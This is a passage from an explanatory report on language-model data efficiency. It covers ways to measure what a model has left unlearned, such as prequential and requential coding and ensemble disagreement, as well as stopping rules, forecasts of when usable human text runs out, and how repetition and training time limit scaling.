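Min's changes to the batch size and the rest of the recipe lowered the measured loss on a fixed billion tokens. They also increased the number of passes before more stopped helping, from 40 to 112 and then to 240 for a model with 153 million parameters. A developer who saw the loss start to rise after pass 40 would have had good reason to stop that run, but no evidence that a model could learn nothing more from the text.

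A floor is therefore an upper bound on what remains unpredictable, if the extrapolation behind it is right. A measured loss is a safer upper bound because it needs no extrapolation, but neither gives a lower bound. The lowest floor that Kim and colleagues estimated for 200 million tokens, 3.17, is about 1.25 nats above the limit their curves approach with unlimited text. Part of that gap comes from facts that the validation text mentions but the small sample leaves out, which no method could recover. The rest comes from regularities in the sample that the method fails to learn. Nobody knows how large either part is.

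### The area under a loss curve

Loss at the end of training shows how much uncertainty is left. We can also use code length to estimate how much structure the model learned during training.

Prequential coding turns training into a way of sending a text. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch with the network's probabilities, and both sides then train their copies on that batch. The improved network encodes the second batch in fewer bits, and so on. Each batch takes as many bits as the network's total loss on it before training on it. Suppose the text has five million tokens:

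| Million tokens | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before training on them, in bits per token | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Excess over the final loss | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The whole message takes 29 million bits. If the network had started with its final loss of 4.5, the message would have taken 22.5 million. The difference, 6.5 million bits, is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues use this area as a quick estimate of structural information. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

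The 29 million bits are an upper bound on the description length of the text, apart from the program that both sides share. The 6.5 million bits are only a proxy because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound on anything. If the shortest description of the text and the model together took 25 million bits, and that of the text given the model took 15 million, the model would account for about 10 million bits, more than the estimate. The area also depends on the learner. A network that takes twice as long to reach the same loss has twice the area, even if it has learned nothing more.

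A flat curve is equally ambiguous. If the network in the example later learned a regularity that brought the loss down to 3.5 bits, the area over the first five million tokens would rise from 6.5 to 11.5 million bits, even though the data had contained that regularity all along. On the parity problem, gradient descent can leave the curve flat from the beginning, which makes the area zero, as it is for noise.

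Prequential coding can test whether more computation on old text helps. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines it, before predicting each new batch, the network trains on everything already sent. The sender and receiver can agree to make many passes over that text or to train an ensemble on it. If the total message gets shorter, the extra computation has produced a better description of the same data. The message length excludes the network's architecture and training settings, so a rule that a researcher has built into them doesn't count as learned.

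### Coding a student with a teacher

Most of a prequential message records which particular words the text contained. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter method that leaves this detail out. In this method, a teacher model trains on real text, and a student model trains only on text it generates itself.

At each step, the student generates many candidate batches with a random number generator shared with the receiver. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to choose one candidate, so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only that candidate's number. The receiver regenerates the batch and trains an identical copy of the student on it. On average this takes about as many bits as the relative entropy between the two models, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher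 gives two possible tokens 80% and 20% and the student gives them 50% each, the relative entropy is 0.28 bits. If both models give them 50%, it is zero, because any draw from the student will do, so unpredictable detail adds almost nothing to the length of the message.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on text and images, using models with 100 million parameters and two billion training tokens. The method used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, whose total message was longer than a file of the model's uncompressed weights.

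The result is an actual code, so its length is an upper bound on the description length of the student, though not of the teacher, and it is only a proxy for the structure in the data. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models took fewer bits to reach the same loss on the same data, so the measured amount depends on which model is learning. The total also never goes down during training, even if the student forgets something it learned earlier. When the student stops needing new bits, this shows only that it matches its teacher. Neither model would learn anything from the output of a good pseudorandom generator, so the message would stay almost empty even though a short program produced the data.

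The same code lengths give an upper bound on loss on new text, but the bound can rise while the loss is still falling, so it isn't a reliable guide to when to stop training. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose. Loss on new text usually keeps falling for several more passes.

### When a model's memory is full

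One could also ask whether a model has room to learn more. In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can memorise by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Qiu and colleagues cite a capacity of about 4 bits per parameter.

By that figure, the largest model that Kim and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, could store 5.6 billion bits. Their 200 million tokens take about one billion bits to encode at a loss of 3.43 nats per token. The model could have stored the whole dataset five times over, yet it did not learn some regularities that an ensemble learned. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, by contrast, could store 280 billion bits, but its training text would take about 14 times as many to encode, even using the model's own predictions.

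The amount of capacity a model has used doesn't show whether learning is complete. A model can fill its capacity by memorizing random strings without learning any general rule. If ordinary text has filled a model's capacity, a larger model may still learn more from the same text. Learning a rule can also free capacity, as when the networks trained on modular addition became simpler once they had found the general method.

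### Disagreement between models

If several models train on the same text and then make different predictions, at least some of them are wrong. The ensemble's gain over its average member, ln(1/Z), depends only on the members' probabilities, so a developer can calculate it on any passage without knowing which token comes next.

For the 300-million-parameter models of Kim and colleagues, the gain from ensembling approaches 0.23 nats as more models are added. Varying only the random starting weights produced most of this gain, and so did varying only the data order. So two networks trained on the same text in the same order make usefully different predictions. This is direct evidence that each has failed to learn something the other learned, or has fitted chance patterns that the other has not.

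Models may also disagree because the training text never states a fact and they guess different answers. Averaging their predictions lowers the expected loss by spreading probability over the guesses, even though the text doesn't show which one is right. Disagreement can therefore make it seem that more structure is left to find than there is.

Agreement between networks is even weaker evidence that nothing is left to learn. On parity, every network may give both labels a probability of one half, so they agree completely without having learned any of the rule. Networks can also agree because they all rely on the simplest clue, as they did with the digit-and-vehicle pictures. Comparing networks with different architectures and training objectives is a better test than changing only the random seed, but those networks can still share a bias.

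### What an average loss can miss

Validation loss averages over every token, so learning a rule that rarely applies barely changes it. If a model learns something that saves 5 nats on one token in 100,000, the average loss falls by 0.00005 nats, far less than the differences between the recipes in this field. Min used 100 million validation tokens to reduce noise, while Kim and colleagues used 4 million, but a change that small would still be easy to overlook. The improvement would be obvious on a test made up of questions that need the rule.

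Testing on new tasks can also distinguish between models that predict their training data in different ways. Finzi and colleagues argue that loss measures how much of the data still looks random to a model, rather than how much reusable structure the model has learned. A developer who looked only at loss would have rejected the better of their two chess models and missed the problem with the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues.

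If scores on such tasks keep rising after the loss has levelled off, training is still doing something useful. A plateau in the scores doesn't show that nothing is left to learn, because the tasks may not need what the model is missing. Someone would have to choose tasks that do need it, and nobody knows which tasks depend on a regularity that hasn't been discovered. Scores on small benchmarks are also noisy, which can hide modest gains.

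### When to stop

A lower validation loss on untouched text, a shorter complete code or a better result on a new task proves that the earlier model had left something unlearned. None of these tests can prove that nothing is left to learn, and Chaitin's theorem rules out a general proof that a long description is the shortest possible. Developers can use a stopping rule only to decide when further search is no longer worth the effort.

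The developer should set the stopping rule before seeing the results. The rule specifies the smallest gain that would justify another doubling of computation, which must be larger than the variation between random seeds. The developer also keeps one validation set for tuning and another for the final comparison, and picks a few tasks that ordinary prediction might miss. If further passes or larger models bring less than that minimum gain, the developer should stop scaling the current method and spend the remaining budget on a different one.

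Mandal and colleagues' results show why the two decisions should be separate. On 100 million tokens, going from 256 to 960 passes lowered their method's loss by 0.016 nats, or about 0.008 per doubling. A developer with a threshold of 0.01 per doubling would stop there. But at 256 passes, the method had already beaten an ensemble of independent models by 0.045 nats without additional passes, so changing the method gained almost three times as much as the extra training.

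The alternatives should differ in kind, and might include stronger regularisation, smaller batches, an ensemble, a different training objective, and higher numerical precision in case rounding errors have stalled the run. Planting a few artificial rules of known difficulty in the training text also helps. If the model fails to learn a planted rule that the text fully determines, a flat loss is weak evidence that it has learned the natural rules of similar difficulty.

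If none of the alternatives reaches the threshold on either the loss or the chosen tasks, the developer can stop and record which methods failed, at what model sizes and with how much computation. The text is still worth keeping, because a method not on the list may get more out of it.

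## How far this would stretch the supply of human text

The practical value of a more data-efficient method depends on how soon developers run short of new text. The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected that, if trends continued, a single training run would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

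### Counting the world's text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives a total of about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count, which could be anywhere between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

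Based on filtering experiments, they then expected that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without harming performance. They multiplied the remainder by three to five, because models can train on the same text several times. With middle values of 20% and 3.9, the 510 trillion tokens become about 100 trillion usable ones, equivalent to about 400 trillion with repetition. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that there are 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text, which agrees with the figure before repetition.

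The growth rate of this stock is uncertain too. The number of internet users rises by 2% to 4% a year, but Google's index seems to have stayed the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year, which includes the 3% that Kim and colleagues use.

Demand grows much faster. Between 2010 and 2024, the datasets behind notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens. A second projection derives demand from computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the single-pass rule recommends 20 tokens per parameter, so a budget of C operations calls for

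D = √(20·C/6)

tokens. Four times the computation therefore requires twice the text. Combining the two projections gave 2028 as the median year of full use, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations on 400 trillion tokens.

Many developers train smaller models on more text than this rule recommends, because small models need less computation to run. If they exceed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of five, the date comes about a year earlier. With a factor of 100, it would have been 2025.

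The team's earlier forecast shows how much the date depends on methods. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They then raised their estimate of the stock fivefold, because carefully filtered web text had worked better than curated collections, and by a further factor of two to five because models could train on the same text several times. These better methods delayed the projected date by about four years, with hardly any new text.

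Adding text from closed platforms and private messages could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the date when models have used all of it by only a year and a half. Training on this text would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write isn't promising either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

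### What developers disclose

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, reports that its 20-trillion-token collection was part of the pretraining data for the 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large. Both figures are well below 100 trillion, so these developers had not exhausted the usable web.

Less is known about the leading closed models, because OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the datasets behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of the computation used, assuming the standard ratio of tokens to parameters. Even with a published total, outsiders couldn't tell how much unused human text a laboratory has left without also knowing the number of passes over the data and the share of it written by models. A total of 20 trillion tokens, for example, could be one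 pass over 20 trillion or four passes over five trillion.

### How many years a gain in efficiency adds

Suppose computation grows fourfold a year, the text needed grows with its square root, and the supply of text grows by 3%. Demand then doubles every year, and a method that gets g times as much out of each token postpones the shortage by

years gained = ln(g) / ln(2/1.03)

Computation may be growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, which would raise the growth in demand for text to 2.24-fold a year.

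| Efficiency gain | Multiple | Years gained, computation growing 4-fold | Years gained, computation growing 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, ensemble of five models | 3.75 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated joint floor | 5.17 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 12.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| The same, compared with four ordinary passes | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The last row matters because the 300-trillion estimate already counts the benefit of a few passes, so adding the full 12.9 to it would count that benefit twice. The web's growth rate hardly matters. At 10% instead of 3%, the 5.17-fold gain would last 2.7 years instead of 2.5.

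Each gain in data efficiency postpones the shortage only once, so developers would have to nearly double efficiency every year to keep up with demand indefinitely. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but nobody knows how much of that progress also reduces the need for text.

The calculation also ignores the extra computation these methods use. The eight models that gave Mandal and colleagues a roughly tenfold gain took about 2.8 × 10^20 operations on 100 million tokens. If the number of passes and the ratio of parameters to tokens stay the same, computation grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^30 operations. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, a fourteenth of that amount, would probably be feasible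 by the end of the decade. A smaller ensemble might keep much of the gain, but no one has tested this on trillions of tokens.

### Do the gains survive at trillions of tokens?

The usable web is about a million times larger than the datasets behind the table. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain will persist, but they base this on datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a less encouraging trend for repetition alone. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens and measured how much new text the repeats could replace. As in the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, D unique tokens are never worth more than D·(1 + R\*), but R\* is no longer a constant:

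R\* = K · (D/N)^−0.42 · N^−0.41

where N is the number of parameters and K is about 56,000. For a model with 14 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, R\* is about 19. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens, it is about 0.25. However many passes such a model made, it would gain no more than from another 2.5 trillion tokens of new text.

If that is right, the factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition nearly disappears for the largest models, and the stock of human text is fully used one to two years sooner. But the calculation extends the fit to a model more than 100 times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained, and their exponents have wide error margins. They also used batches of 512 sequences throughout, and Min found that repetition helps much less at that size than with small batches. They didn't test ensembles, so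 their results don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues' prediction.

In their fit, the benefit of paraphrased text falls even faster as models get larger. Extrapolating it implies that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. But the paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a better model might produce more useful ones.

Even if the multiple holds, it lowers the loss by less as datasets grow. At 200 million tokens, the 5.17-fold gain lowered the loss by 0.58 nats. At 10 trillion tokens, using the constants Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it would lower the loss by only about 0.035 nats, because the whole data term has shrunk to 0.09.

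Developers can also make some progress without a new method by enlarging the model after they have used all the text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains could match those from up to 100 times more computation under normal scaling before they level off. If computation grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

### Training steps have to wait for each other

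Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a long run takes time as well as processors. Min estimated what this would mean for a 70-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on 10 trillion tokens. Curves fitted to much smaller models gave 214 passes as the point where the loss comes within 0.001 nats of its minimum, and a best batch size of 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That makes

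214 × 10^13 / (1,536 × 4,096) ≈ 340 million steps

At about 2.1 seconds per step, the run would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 processors. Large laboratories already have more processors than that, so the obstacle is the length of the run.

One way to shorten the run with extra processors is to process more text in each step (a larger batch), so that the run needs fewer steps. But large batches raise the lowest loss the model can reach. When Min allowed a 1.5-billion-parameter model only enough time for about 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 processors gave the lowest loss. With time for 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 processors did better.

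The other way is to split the work within each step across more processors. This leaves the result unchanged, but the processors spend more and more of their time exchanging data. In Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, using eight times as many processors made each step 3.75 times faster, and adding more gave no further speedup. At that speed, the 22.6 years would fall to about six, on roughly 49,000 processors.

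Six years is still far too long. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better hardware and algorithms can overtake them. In nine months, Min's model would complete about seven passes, or 27 with the faster steps. Ensembles avoid part of this problem because their members can train at the same time.

Min calls the 22.6-year estimate illustrative. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had 3 billion tokens. The estimate also conflicts with the law of Qin and colleagues, which implies that the second pass would give this model about 98% of all the benefit it can get from repetition. At most one of these extrapolations can be right, and whether serial time matters at all depends on which, if either, is right.

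Limits on training time could also slow the growth in demand for text. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If computation then grew only 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold, a 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency would last 3.3 years.

### "Peak data" and learning from experience

In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a shortage of data would stall the scaling of AI. Ilya Sutskever has since said that the world has reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has claimed that developers have exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports both statements and disputes this description of the situation. Taken literally, Musk's claim doesn't fit the disclosed dataset sizes. Sutskever's is easier to defend, since a stock of text that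 grows by a few per cent a year can't support datasets that keep doubling.

A limit on human text did not stop frontier models from improving in 2025 and 2026. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. Much of the progress therefore came from a method that doesn't need more web text. The slower improvement of the other models is weak evidence of a data shortage, though, because developers had also moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

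In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI systems will come to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, because human data can't take them much beyond human knowledge. The success of reasoning models partly supports this view, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But these models first learn from human text, and people still supply much of the later training material. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, says that companies increasingly pay experts for demonstrations and turn real software into training exercises. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. The essay also notes that skills learned through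 reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other tasks.

Some researchers therefore see data efficiency as the central problem. Q Labs expects data, rather than computation, to limit AI eventually. People show that much greater efficiency is possible. Educating Silicon estimates that a 20-year-old has taken in about 200 million tokens of language. Kim and colleagues' main dataset is about the same size, and Llama 3's is about 75,000 times as large. People also learn from sight, touch and action, so the comparison doesn't show that 200 million tokens of text would be enough on their own.

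Others consider the shortage manageable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that finding enough data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be hard, but generated text, images and video should make it possible. Forethought argues that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more high-quality text, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Nobody can measure what would have happened with more text, but the capability scores are consistent with this view.

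Forethought distinguishes between a shortage of data and shortages of quality and coverage. More passes over the data, ensembles and better regularisation mainly help with quantity. They can't teach a model skills that people rarely write down, such as judging which experiment is worth running. Developers need new records of people at work for those skills, or tasks in which a model can try something and get feedback on whether it succeeded.
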